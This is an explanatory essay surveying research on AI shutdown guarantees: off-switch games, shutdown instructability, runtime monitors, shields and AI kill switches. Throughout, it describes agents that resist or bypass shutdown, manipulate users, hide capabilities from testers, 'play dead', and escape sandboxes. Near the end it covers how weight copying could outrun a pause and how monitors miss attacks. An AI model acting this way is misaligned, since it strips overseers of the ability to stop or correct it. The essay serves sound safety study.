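The robot that knows only about speed would fail to match any order to take the medium route, so it would keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots with the check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

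The check would even catch the sign error if the owner and robot played the game repeatedly. An owner with something irreplaceable on the shelf would keep ordering the robot to sweep, while the robot, following its faulty model, would keep choosing to clear the shelf. Carey accepts that the check can prevent a bad plan, but gives an example of a fault it misses.

In the example, the robot's software treats two actions as one, and the robot performs the worse of the two whenever it selects that action. A garage robot might store both "put it on the shelf" and "put it in the trash" as "put it away." The owner tells it to put things on the shelf. The robot records this as "put it away," which matches its prediction, so it gets a perfect score. When the trial ends, it goes on putting the owner's things in the trash.

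Even if shutting down is the better action, the robot can pass the check and ignore every order to stop. Failing the check wouldn't help, because the robot would then fall back on obeying orders that it misinterprets. A person in the garage would immediately see that something was wrong, but the check can't detect the fault because it compares the robot's predictions with the robot's own record of the orders, which contains the same error.

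### A small module that people can verify

Carey concludes that fixing some kinds of misspecification leaves a system just as resistant to correction when it has another kind. To cover every kind through uncertainty, designers would need a system that was uncertain about everything that could matter. In practice they would have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and let the system learn whatever mattered in every future situation where its values might be wrong.

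Carey therefore proposes three requirements for a value learning system:

1. A small, verified module watches for shutdown commands and can override the system's actions.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The off switch's safety properties should hold even if there are errors in the reward function, the prior, the list of actions or other parts of the system. A small incentive to keep the off-switch module intact matters because a system that is indifferent to the module might take it apart for a trivial benefit.

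The incentives are much harder to guarantee than the override, because the system calculates its gains and losses using the same reward function and world model that may be faulty. For instance, a programmer's sign error in the reward for keeping the module could give the system a small reward for removing it. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a value learning system that meets all three requirements, but doesn't construct one.

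MIRI, which funded the research, adds in its announcement, *New paper*, that a system needs further defenses even if it learns its utility function. MIRI hopes designers can provide them by dividing the system into modules.

### The case for assuming less

Carey's main argument for a separate module is that people need a shutdown button when their other safeguards have failed. The off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies when a system's designers have made no errors in its prior or reward function, but designers who could count on making no such errors would have much less need for a button.

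No last resort can be sure to survive the failure of everything else, but it is reasonable to require that it rarely fail in the same systems that need stopping. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters with an example of ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time and any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in 10 billion, but if the failures always coincide, this happens 10% of the time, which is no better than having a single safeguard.

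The same reasoning applies to the garage robots. The button that relies on the robot's inferences fails in the 10% of robots that are faulty, so the owner still has a 10% chance of getting a faulty robot that won't stop. A relay that failed at random one time in five would reduce that chance to 2%, as long as the robot couldn't get around it. It would be the better safeguard even though it failed twice as often. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual circumstances, even over techniques that fail less.

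Dung and Mai also find signs that shared failures are common. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions that could make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques, including training on human ratings and training on AI ratings, were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They left out monitoring and other controls that operate outside the model, which they consider promising because these work so differently from the techniques they compared.

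A rule that does not depend on a system's judgment about what is best can still depend on its beliefs about what it is doing. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, relies mostly on the model's judgment but adds some hard constraints, such as never assisting in a bioweapons attack, "in case our other efforts fail." Anthropic accepts that the constraints will sometimes have bad results. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out such an attack.

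These rules could stop a model that has reasoned its way to a harmful plan, but they offer less protection against false beliefs. They are meant mainly for cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action is forbidden. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could unknowingly contribute to an outcome such as a pandemic without breaking any of them.

Another argument for assuming less is that each assumption adds a chance of error. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that a method that depends on four uncertain things is more likely to work than one that depends on five, all else equal. If a design needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

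Real assumptions are unlikely to be independent. If ten assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, were always true or false together, the chance that all were true would be 95%. If no two were ever false at the same time, it would be 50%. When assumptions tend to be false together, a design that needs all of them to be true is therefore more reliable, but a set of backup safeguards, where only one has to work, is less reliable.

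Counting assumptions can also be misleading. A design that rests on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true is less reliable than one that rests on ten assumptions, each with a 95% chance.

A false assumption does not always lead to failure. The off-switch theorem assumes a rational human, but a robot with accurate beliefs may still defer to a human who makes many mistakes. The 60% is the chance that a proof applies, and the system may well stop in some of the cases where it doesn't.

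Neth describes a dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions about how an agent reasons lead to interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but guarantee little. Assumptions in between might avoid both problems, but Neth thinks we know too little about future AI to be confident of finding them.

The difficulty arises even for an AI whose goal is to shut itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a design in which the AI would have to break out of an inner sandbox to reach its shutdown button. Proving this design safe would require assuming, among other things, that the AI's capabilities don't jump too suddenly and that it correctly pursues the correct objective. The paper suggests a more modest aim: proving that adding the mechanism to other safeguards never makes things less safe. Such a proof would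 be valuable for hard overrides too, but it would need to account for the people involved, because having a button might lead them to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

In Worley's terms, releasing a system because of a safeguard that doesn't work is a false positive, and rejecting a design that would have worked is a false negative. Worley argues that with highly advanced AI, a false negative mostly causes delay, while a false positive could be catastrophic. For instance, if failure would do 100 times as much harm as success would do good, a design should be just over 99% likely to work before anyone uses it.

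The strength of this argument depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Worley assumes that advanced AI will turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. That assumption doesn't fit an agent that might delete somebody's email. Caution is also less attractive if the cautious option doesn't work. In one of Worley's examples, the safer assumption is that advanced AIs will not have minds, because methods that act only on their code and behavior should work whether or not the AIs have minds. But Worley doubts that anyone can make those methods succeed, and so recommends the riskier assumption.

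### A shutdown request as evidence

Every method fails if someone builds it wrongly, as defenders of value learning can point out, but some faults are much easier to find than others. A relay with a welded contact won't stop a robot, but the owner will discover this the first time they test the button. The robot with the sign error could work for years in garages full of junk without doing anything wrong.

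Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent a press. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is evidence of danger, so a reasonably well-informed system would want to comply, and points out that nobody in Thornley's model has yet asked the agent to stop. Because a catastrophe is so bad, a request that raised the agent's estimate of the risk only slightly could change its preference.

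Suppose an agent thinks that finishing its task is worth 10, that a catastrophe would be worth −10,000, and that the chance of one is 1 in 10,000. Continuing is then worth about 9. The agent also believes that people ask for a shutdown 90% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 1% of the time when it isn't. After a request, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 0.9%, and continuing is worth about −79. The agent stops, although it still thinks the people are almost certainly wrong.

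The result changes if the agent believes that false alarms are more common. If it thinks people ask for a shutdown 20% of the time when nothing is wrong, continuing is still worth about 5.5 after the request, so it continues. With these payoffs, it stops only if it thinks people are at least ten times as likely to ask when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. Regular testing could make such an agent less responsive. If its owner pressed the button every morning and the agent couldn't tell a test from a real emergency, it would learn that usually nothing is wrong when the button is pressed.

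The agent's model must also include the possibility that its actions could cause a catastrophe, and it must count the catastrophe as a loss. The robot with the sign error counts the destruction of an irreplaceable object as a gain of 54, so more evidence that the object is there increases its incentive to continue. If an agent's software stores "stop" and "continue" as the same command, the agent won't detect that anyone has made a request.

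Thorstad gives a second reason to expect compliance, which requires the agent to have fewer true beliefs. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may regard ignoring a request as bad in itself. It wouldn't have to work out whether people had good reasons for the request, but it would still have to understand it, and its designers would have to have instilled this concern correctly.

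The robot with the sign error is a precise example of the badly confused agents that Thorstad's argument doesn't cover, but it is hypothetical, so it can't show how often real ones will occur. Thorstad argues that current models apply what they have learned to new situations fairly reliably, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. However, Dung and Mai cite experiments in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave in many other areas, so the generalization Thorstad relies on can also spread the effects of bad training.

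Thorstad also warns that designs based on pessimistic assumptions can carry a high "safety tax," or loss of usefulness. The size of this loss depends on the design. In the garage game, the hard override makes a correctly built robot less useful only if the owner stops it by mistake. The objection is stronger against designs that change a system's goals, because these can affect its work even when nobody is trying to stop it.

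## How can a shutdown guarantee be defined without trusting the system's beliefs?

Carey wants a shutdown mechanism to keep working when a system's reward function, prior or world model is wrong. Proving or testing this requires a definition of "working" that doesn't depend on the system's beliefs. Carey and Everitt offer one based on what actually happens to the system and the people around it.

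### A causal model of shutdown

The model follows a shutdown request through five variables, each of which can affect the later ones:

1. D₁ is what the system does before anyone tells it to stop.
2. H is the human's instruction, where H = 0 is a request to shut down.
3. D₂ is how the system responds to the instruction.
4. S is whether shutdown really happens. S = 0 means that the system and all its subagents have stopped.
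5. U is the value of the outcome to the human, where 0 is neutral.

Suppose the garage robot spends the morning programming a second robot to take boxes to the dump. When the owner presses the button, the first robot stops but the second keeps driving. The first robot obeyed at D₂, yet S isn't 0, because its choice at D₁ had already made a full shutdown impossible. In a model with one variable for both D₂ and S, this would count as a success. Separate variables also allow for a hard override, where the request produces S = 0 whatever the robot chooses at D₂.

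This model represents all three ways a stop can fail. A stop is ignored if the system's response at D₂ doesn't lead to shutdown, bypassed if its action at D₁ has already broken the connection between H and S, and unused if its action at D₁ has left the human without a reason to request shutdown.

The running example in Carey and Everitt is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The conversation is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them. If it doesn't manipulate anyone and follows instructions, it talks only to the users who benefit, for an average value of 1/2 across all users.

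### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

A system is *obedient* if it shuts down with probability 1 when the human's instruction is set to "shut down", written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the instruction is set by intervention, even in situations where the human wouldn't have given it. A robot that would ignore a press of its shutdown button on a Sunday isn't obedient, even if its owner never presses the button on Sundays.

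As before, *vigilance* means that the human requests shutdown whenever their information favors stopping, but here the system has to ensure that the human is vigilant. A human with no information can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but better information lets them request it less often.

*Caution* means shutting the system down would have expected utility of at least 0. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if the robot has knocked out a post and is now holding up the garage roof, even a vigilant owner might not press the button.

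An owner can count as vigilant even when the robot withholds information that would change their decision. Suppose letting a robot continue is worth 1 in nine garages out of ten and −5 in the tenth, and stopping it is worth 0. An owner who can't tell which kind of garage they have expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from continuing, so they count as vigilant even if they never press the button. If the robot told them, a vigilant owner would stop it in the bad garages, and the average would rise to 0.9. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their formal definition allows the robot to stay silent here.

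### Why the conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that if a system is shutdown instructable, the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides situations into two groups according to what the human knows:

- *Continuing looks worse than stopping.* A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system shuts down, so the result is the same as stopping.
- *Continuing looks at least as good as stopping.* Whatever happens next, the average result is at least as good as stopping.

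Averaging over both groups gives

E[U] ≥ E[U if the system shuts down] ≥ 0

where the last step is the caution condition. This is a guarantee about averages, and a particular run can still go badly.

Corrigibility alone doesn't provide this guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an assistant in a one-round off-switch game can meet all the applicable desiderata from Soares and colleagues and still leave the human worse off on average. An assistant can also benefit the human while violating them.

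The conditions also allow some things that those desiderata rule out. Soares and colleagues don't want a system to have a reason to cause a button press, but a system that ensures vigilance may have to give people information that leads them to press the button. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage them. Some manipulation also remains possible. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might let it continue because the overall result is good.

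### Weaker guarantees

*Weak shutdown instructability* replaces obedience with a condition that covers only the shutdown requests people actually make. A robot that would ignore its shutdown button on Sundays can still satisfy this condition if its owner never presses the button on a Sunday. The proof still holds because it uses only requests that occur.

*Shutdown alignment* means that the system shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to request it, whether or not anyone does. Together with caution, this also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. But a chatbot that manipulates every user and then does the opposite of what they ask can still be shutdown aligned. Its average utility is still 1/2 because the two reversals cancel out.

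This strategy depends on a correct belief about manipulation. If the manipulation has no effect, the chatbot ends the conversations that help people and continues the harmful ones, for an average of −1/2. A chatbot that obeys without manipulating still averages 1/2. Carey and Everitt give a similar example in which a value learning system has to guess how manipulation will affect an operator's reports. It averages more than 2/3 if it guesses correctly and −2/3 if it doesn't, while a system that follows the reports without manipulating the operator averages 2/3 either way.

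*Non-obstruction* requires a system to do at least as well as shutting down, even if the human's wants and actions change. The manipulative chatbot fails this test because, if its users came to care only about being obeyed, it would average −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. They therefore require both with probability 1, because if the system would disobey in any situation, some possible change in human wishes would make that disobedience arbitrarily harmful. However, non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so the robot holding up the roof could still be non-obstructive.

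### Whose probabilities?

Most models of this kind assume that every agent starts with correct beliefs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops that assumption by giving each agent its own model of the situation, separate from an objective model of it.

In the main example, a human tests whether an AI reports its abilities honestly and will deploy it if it does. The AI wrongly believes that the human is checking for dangerous abilities and can't see them directly. It has high abilities with probability 0.1, and it gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The AI therefore expects an average of 1 from always claiming low abilities and 0.8 from honesty. The true values are reversed, because the human rejects the AI whenever it hides high abilities.

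A condition that holds in the AI's model can therefore fail in the objective one. The shutdown conditions covered so far divide as follows:

| Condition | Whose probabilities it uses |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The real ones |
| Vigilance | The real ones, given what the human knows |
| Caution | The real ones |
| No reason to stop people from pressing the button | The system's |
| Deference in the off-switch game | The system's |
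| Switch preservation in *Core Safety Values* | The system's |

Vigilance depends on the human's information, not their opinion, so an owner who sees smoke but wrongly concludes that all is well isn't vigilant. The system's beliefs affect the first three conditions only through its actions.

The switch-preservation condition penalizes the assistant by the change in its own estimate of the chance that the off switch works. A robot that unplugs its relay after mistaking it for junk expects no change, so it receives no penalty. It isn't obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, because pressing the button no longer stops it. The same framework also rewards the assistant for asking before it acts, regardless of what it predicts. Asking could save the relay if the owner recognized it.

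A definition based on real outcomes doesn't give designers a way to build a system that meets it. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy their three conditions. But the algorithm has to calculate which policies satisfy them, and if it uses the robot's faulty model, it will accept the plan to unplug the relay. It also requires the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had that function would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

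They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate plans to help people stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects to encourage caution. Carey's later thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), still lists how to ensure vigilance as an open problem. Carey adds that current systems may not have a causal model of their environment, and that designers may be unable to read one spread across millions of network weights.

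Someone also has to supply the "real" probabilities. Foxabbott and colleagues note that the objective model can be read as the beliefs of whoever builds it. On that reading, a proof of obedience depends on the designers' beliefs instead of the system's. This is still an improvement if the designers can test their assumptions, as the owner can with the relay.

### A guarantee for every belief

The demand that a stop should survive false beliefs can be written as a single statement. The following version is an illustration that extends Carey and Everitt's obedience condition. Let B be a set of beliefs the system might have, and let π_b be what it does if it has belief b. The demand is:

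For every b in B, P_real(S = 0 | do(H = 0), π_b) = 1

Whichever of these beliefs the system has, it halts in the real environment when someone sends the signal. Replacing P_real with P_b, the system's own probabilities, would make the condition much weaker, because each system would only have to *expect* that it would halt.

Suppose there is a gray box on the robot's back that could be either its stop relay or an old battery pack. It is in fact the relay. The robot believes this with probability b. Throwing out a useless battery pack scores 1, throwing out the relay scores −10, and leaving the box alone scores 0. The robot therefore throws it out if

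(1 − b) × 1 − b × 10 > 0

which is true when b is less than 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee holds if B contains only beliefs of at least 10%, because a robot with any of these beliefs keeps its relay. It fails if B contains every value from 0 to 1, because a robot with b = 0 throws out the relay. That robot fully expects the button to work afterward, so it satisfies the weaker condition even though it can't be stopped.

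Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.1%, but no finite penalty protects the relay from a robot that is certain the relay is a battery pack. Bolting a steel plate over the relay would protect it whatever the robot believed, as long as the robot couldn't remove the plate. The guarantee would then depend on the strength of the plate and of the robot's arms, which the owner can measure.

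Choosing B for a more capable system is difficult. If B is too small, it may leave out the mistake the system makes. If B includes every possible belief, some belief may lead the system to do almost anything it is capable of. The guarantee then has to come from limits on what the system can do or from a decision rule that doesn't use the belief in question. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a proof with a similar problem, since it would require designers to anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the inner sandbox.

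Checking the guarantee can also be impossible in principle. *Core Safety Values* proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running. A program that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. The result doesn't rule out proofs about particular designs, and the paper shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

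### How much can change before shutdown fails?

The relay example keeps the real environment fixed, but designers usually test a system in one setting and use it in another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether a system that shuts down in the test setting will also shut down where it is used. The paper represents an environment as a set of states, with rewards and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. Some states, such as being switched off, are "safe", and the system can never leave them.

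The first theorem covers systems that are close to optimal. Suppose every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in at most N + 1 steps, as long as no unsafe state there closely resembles a safe one.

Two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are also close. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in one to the closest state in the other.

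The condition about lookalike states is necessary because a system could otherwise "play dead." Imagine a state that is almost the same as being switched off, except that the system earns a reward of 0.001 per step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of waking up and going back to work. Suppose the distance measure gives a weight of 0.1 to rewards and 0.9 to what happens next, and that the working state is at distance 1 from being off. The distance d between playing dead and being off then satisfies

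d = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × d)

which gives d ≈ 0.01. The two states are very close, yet one is permanent and the other lasts about 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that replacing the off state with a lookalike of this kind can be an arbitrarily small change, after which near-optimal policies never shut down.

The theorem allows for some false beliefs because it defines "near-optimal" by the reward a system actually collects, not by what would be best given its beliefs. In the notation of the relay example, B is the set of beliefs that reduce the system's actual reward by less than ε. The theorem doesn't apply to a system whose mistakes reduce its reward by more than that, and such a system may well be the one that people need to stop.

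The second theorem holds however well or badly the system performs. It covers any fixed policy that responds smoothly to its inputs, including a language model, and limits how quickly the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. For language models, Gunter and colleagues measure a change in the input by how far it moves the input's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. They multiply this distance by the number of states and by a bound on how sharply the model's output can respond, then add any change in how the environment reacts.

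For small enough changes, the fall in the probability of shutdown is at most the distance multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

where λ is a number below 1 that gets closer to 1 as the system takes longer to settle into a final state. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a distance of 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 11 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100 and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless at that distance.

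Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be practical. The move from Summer Yue's small trial inbox to the real one would probably have been far too large for the theorems to cover. Their definition of safety is also much weaker than shutdown instructability, because it requires only that a system eventually shuts down. A system can qualify even if it resists a shutdown request for some time, or if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of switching itself off at each step and so runs for a million steps on average.

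The second theorem may also become less useful as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will tend to be further apart, and the theorem will guarantee less about its behavior outside the test. Developers can at least measure the distance between the embeddings without asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested.

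## Can a machine be stopped from outside, whatever it believes?

Engineers were building stops that don't depend on a controller's beliefs long before AI agents became a concern. They usually keep the part that stops a machine separate from the part that runs it, much as Carey proposes with a small verified module. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, relied on software for both, and it gave several patients massive overdoses.

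### The Therac-25

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored its electron beam. The Therac-25 relied on software for both jobs, according to Create Digital. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive radiation overdoses, some of them fatal.

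A check inside a program can share the program's errors. If the software wrongly records that the machine is set up for a low dose, a check that reads the same record will pass. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the first safety analysis left out the software, even though the machine relied on it for almost all of its safety. When problems began, investigators assumed the hardware was to blame and examined only that.

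The final *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* called for ten hardware changes, the most significant being interlocks. The repairs also included a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Whatever settings the software had recorded, the circuit could prevent a second unsafe pulse, though not the first.

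Software continued to replace interlocks after the Therac-25 accidents. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software had often replaced hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them.

### The Simplex architecture

A radiation machine can just switch off its beam, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall. For machines like this, a separate stop needs its own way of controlling the machine. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, provides one using three parts:

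1. A *high-performance controller* normally runs the machine. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to trust it.
2. A *safe controller* can do much less, such as braking or holding a position, but it is simple enough for people to verify.
3. A *monitor* repeatedly checks the state of the machine. If the machine is about to leave the region from which the safe controller can recover, the monitor disconnects the high-performance controller and connects the safe one. It can switch back once the machine is well inside that region.

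Suppose a warehouse robot is driving toward a wall at its top speed of 3 meters per second. Its brakes slow it by at least 2 meters per second every second, even on a wet floor. The monitor reads the robot's speed and its distance to the wall ten times a second.

From this speed, the robot needs up to 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 meters to stop. It can also travel 0.3 meters before the next check. The monitor therefore leaves the high-performance controller in charge only if the wall is at least 2.55 meters away, and otherwise it applies the brakes. (At lower speeds it would also have to allow for the robot speeding up between checks.)

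The monitor's calculation uses only speed, distance and worst-case braking. Its result is therefore the same even if the high-performance controller predicts with complete confidence that the wall is a shadow, or that its owner wants it to go faster.

The monitor can still be wrong about those. If spilled oil halves the braking force, the robot needs 4.5 meters to stop and could hit the wall at about 2.1 meters per second. If the sensor overestimates the distance by one meter, the robot could hit the wall at 2 meters per second.

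Worst-case assumptions also make the robot less useful. On a dry floor, where the brakes might be twice as strong, it would stop more than a meter short of the wall. Assuming stronger brakes would let the robot work closer to walls, but it would no longer be guaranteed to stop in time on a wet floor.

### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture around neural networks on two machines. One was a pendulum that a motorized arm must keep upright. Its monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller should be able to recover.

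The network balanced the pendulum until the index reached 1. The safe controller then took over until the index fell to 0.1. The gap between these thresholds kept the two controllers from switching back and forth too often. In one trial, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum toward falling, and the safe controller recovered it. The monitor could also switch controllers if the network's commands arrived late. The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

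Nobody can calculate the exact edge of the recoverable region for a system like this, so Nesti and colleagues used a cautious estimate. In simulations that varied the machine's physical parameters by 5%, they found no unrecoverable states inside the estimated region. They acknowledge that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

The pendulum experiments also lacked a safeguard like the extra 0.3 meters in the warehouse example. The monitor checked where the pendulum was, not where the next command would take it, so one very bad command could in principle have put it beyond recovery, though none did.

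The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. As it neared an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 meter per second. If it got closer still, the monitor stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

The network and the monitor ran on the same board, but in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can't directly reach each other's memory. Only the monitor's virtual machine controlled the motors, and it had no internet access. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands through its virtual machine. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the course.

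The size of the safety zones at the rover's sides did depend on the network. The corridor was only about two meters wide, so the researchers made these zones small to avoid needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could never command more than 1 meter per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so their reasoning no longer applied, although the run ended well.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the architecture is attractive because developers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument, but that a widely used way of certifying such systems removes this advantage.

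A monitor that intervenes too early wastes much of the learned controller's ability. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by giving the monitor several safe controllers to choose from. The learned controller can then operate wherever at least one of them could bring the robot back to safety. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. The monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than 10% of each control cycle.

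### Shielding a learning agent

A learning agent normally has to try dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous. A shield filters out these actions before the agent can try them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a shield on an agent that must cross a slippery grid without falling into lava.

The software first uses a model of the grid to calculate the risk of each action in each position. The risk is the chance that the agent will ever fall into lava if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. During training, the shield removes every action whose risk is above a threshold, which was 1% in one test and 0.1% in another. This kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. The shield works even if the agent expects a high reward for falling in.

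A shield is outside the learner, so it doesn't depend on how the agent learns. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), for example, can filter the actions of any reinforcement learning algorithm.

A low risk threshold for each action can still allow a high risk overall. An agent that took 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9% chance of slipping into the lava, would fall in about 60% of the time. The shield's model could also be wrong, for instance by underestimating how slippery the floor is.

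Some shields learn their risk estimates instead of calculating them from a known model. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a learned "backup critic" estimates risk. Such a shield can work even when the agent's beliefs are false, provided this other learned component predicts correctly. Developers can at least test that component separately.

### What the monitor needs

Monitors and shields of this kind have four main requirements:

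- The sensors have to report the true state of the machine.
- The model of the machine's physical limits has to be correct.
- There has to be a safe state that the machine can reach in time.
- The controller must not be able to alter the monitor, its sensors or the safe controller.

Engineers can do a lot about the first two. They can measure braking on a wet floor and add a second distance sensor with a different design, so that the two sensors don't fail together. *GURU* reports that using different designs is the established defense in digital nuclear controls, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies this idea to how autonomous machines perceive their surroundings.

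Finding a safe state is much harder for a general-purpose AI agent than for a rover. A rover standing still in a corridor is safe, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave some records in neither place.

The monitor would also need an equivalent of braking distance, a measure of how close the agent is to doing something irreversible. This is hard to define because the same command can delete a temporary file or a company's only backup. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which presents a way to check AI agents' proposed changes to cloud systems, contrasts this problem with the formally defined limits that shields usually enforce. A gate can reliably block unapproved changes, but the judgment that a change is safe remains probabilistic.

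Designers could allow only actions that they know how to reverse, such as edits to a database with a tested backup. This would work for some jobs, but an agent that could never send an email or make a payment would be much less useful.

A coding agent's monitor is also harder to protect. The rover's network outputs only a speed and a turning rate, which can't rewrite the monitor's code. A coding agent can write programs and run commands, some of which could disable a monitor on the same computer. An agent clearing unused programs from a server might also delete the monitor by mistake, as the garage robot did with its relay.

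Running the monitor on separate hardware makes this less likely, but the separation has to withstand whatever the agent can do. In September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* counted three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them.

Simplex may still suit AI agents in fields that already have verified tools to fall back on, which most office work lacks. *GURU* applies it to engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, and a set of rules chooses between those actions and verified fallback software, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

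### Emergency stops for AI systems

If no safe controller is available, people can still try to cut off an AI system's computers, network or power. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, compares this with the single switch that shuts off every machine in a factory. He says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality."

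How hard it is to stop a system from outside depends on where it is running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Disrupting the internet, for example, would greatly damage society and probably still not stop the AI.

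Companies have built ways to stop AI agents at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI changed its own procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

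Pausing by default is a good choice, because people don't have to agree on what is happening before the system stops. But 30 minutes may be too long if an agent can copy itself. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send a complete copy of a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) elsewhere in about 13 minutes.

The stop also goes unused if the monitor misses the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each, the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures don't show how often the monitoring would miss an ordinary mistake. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

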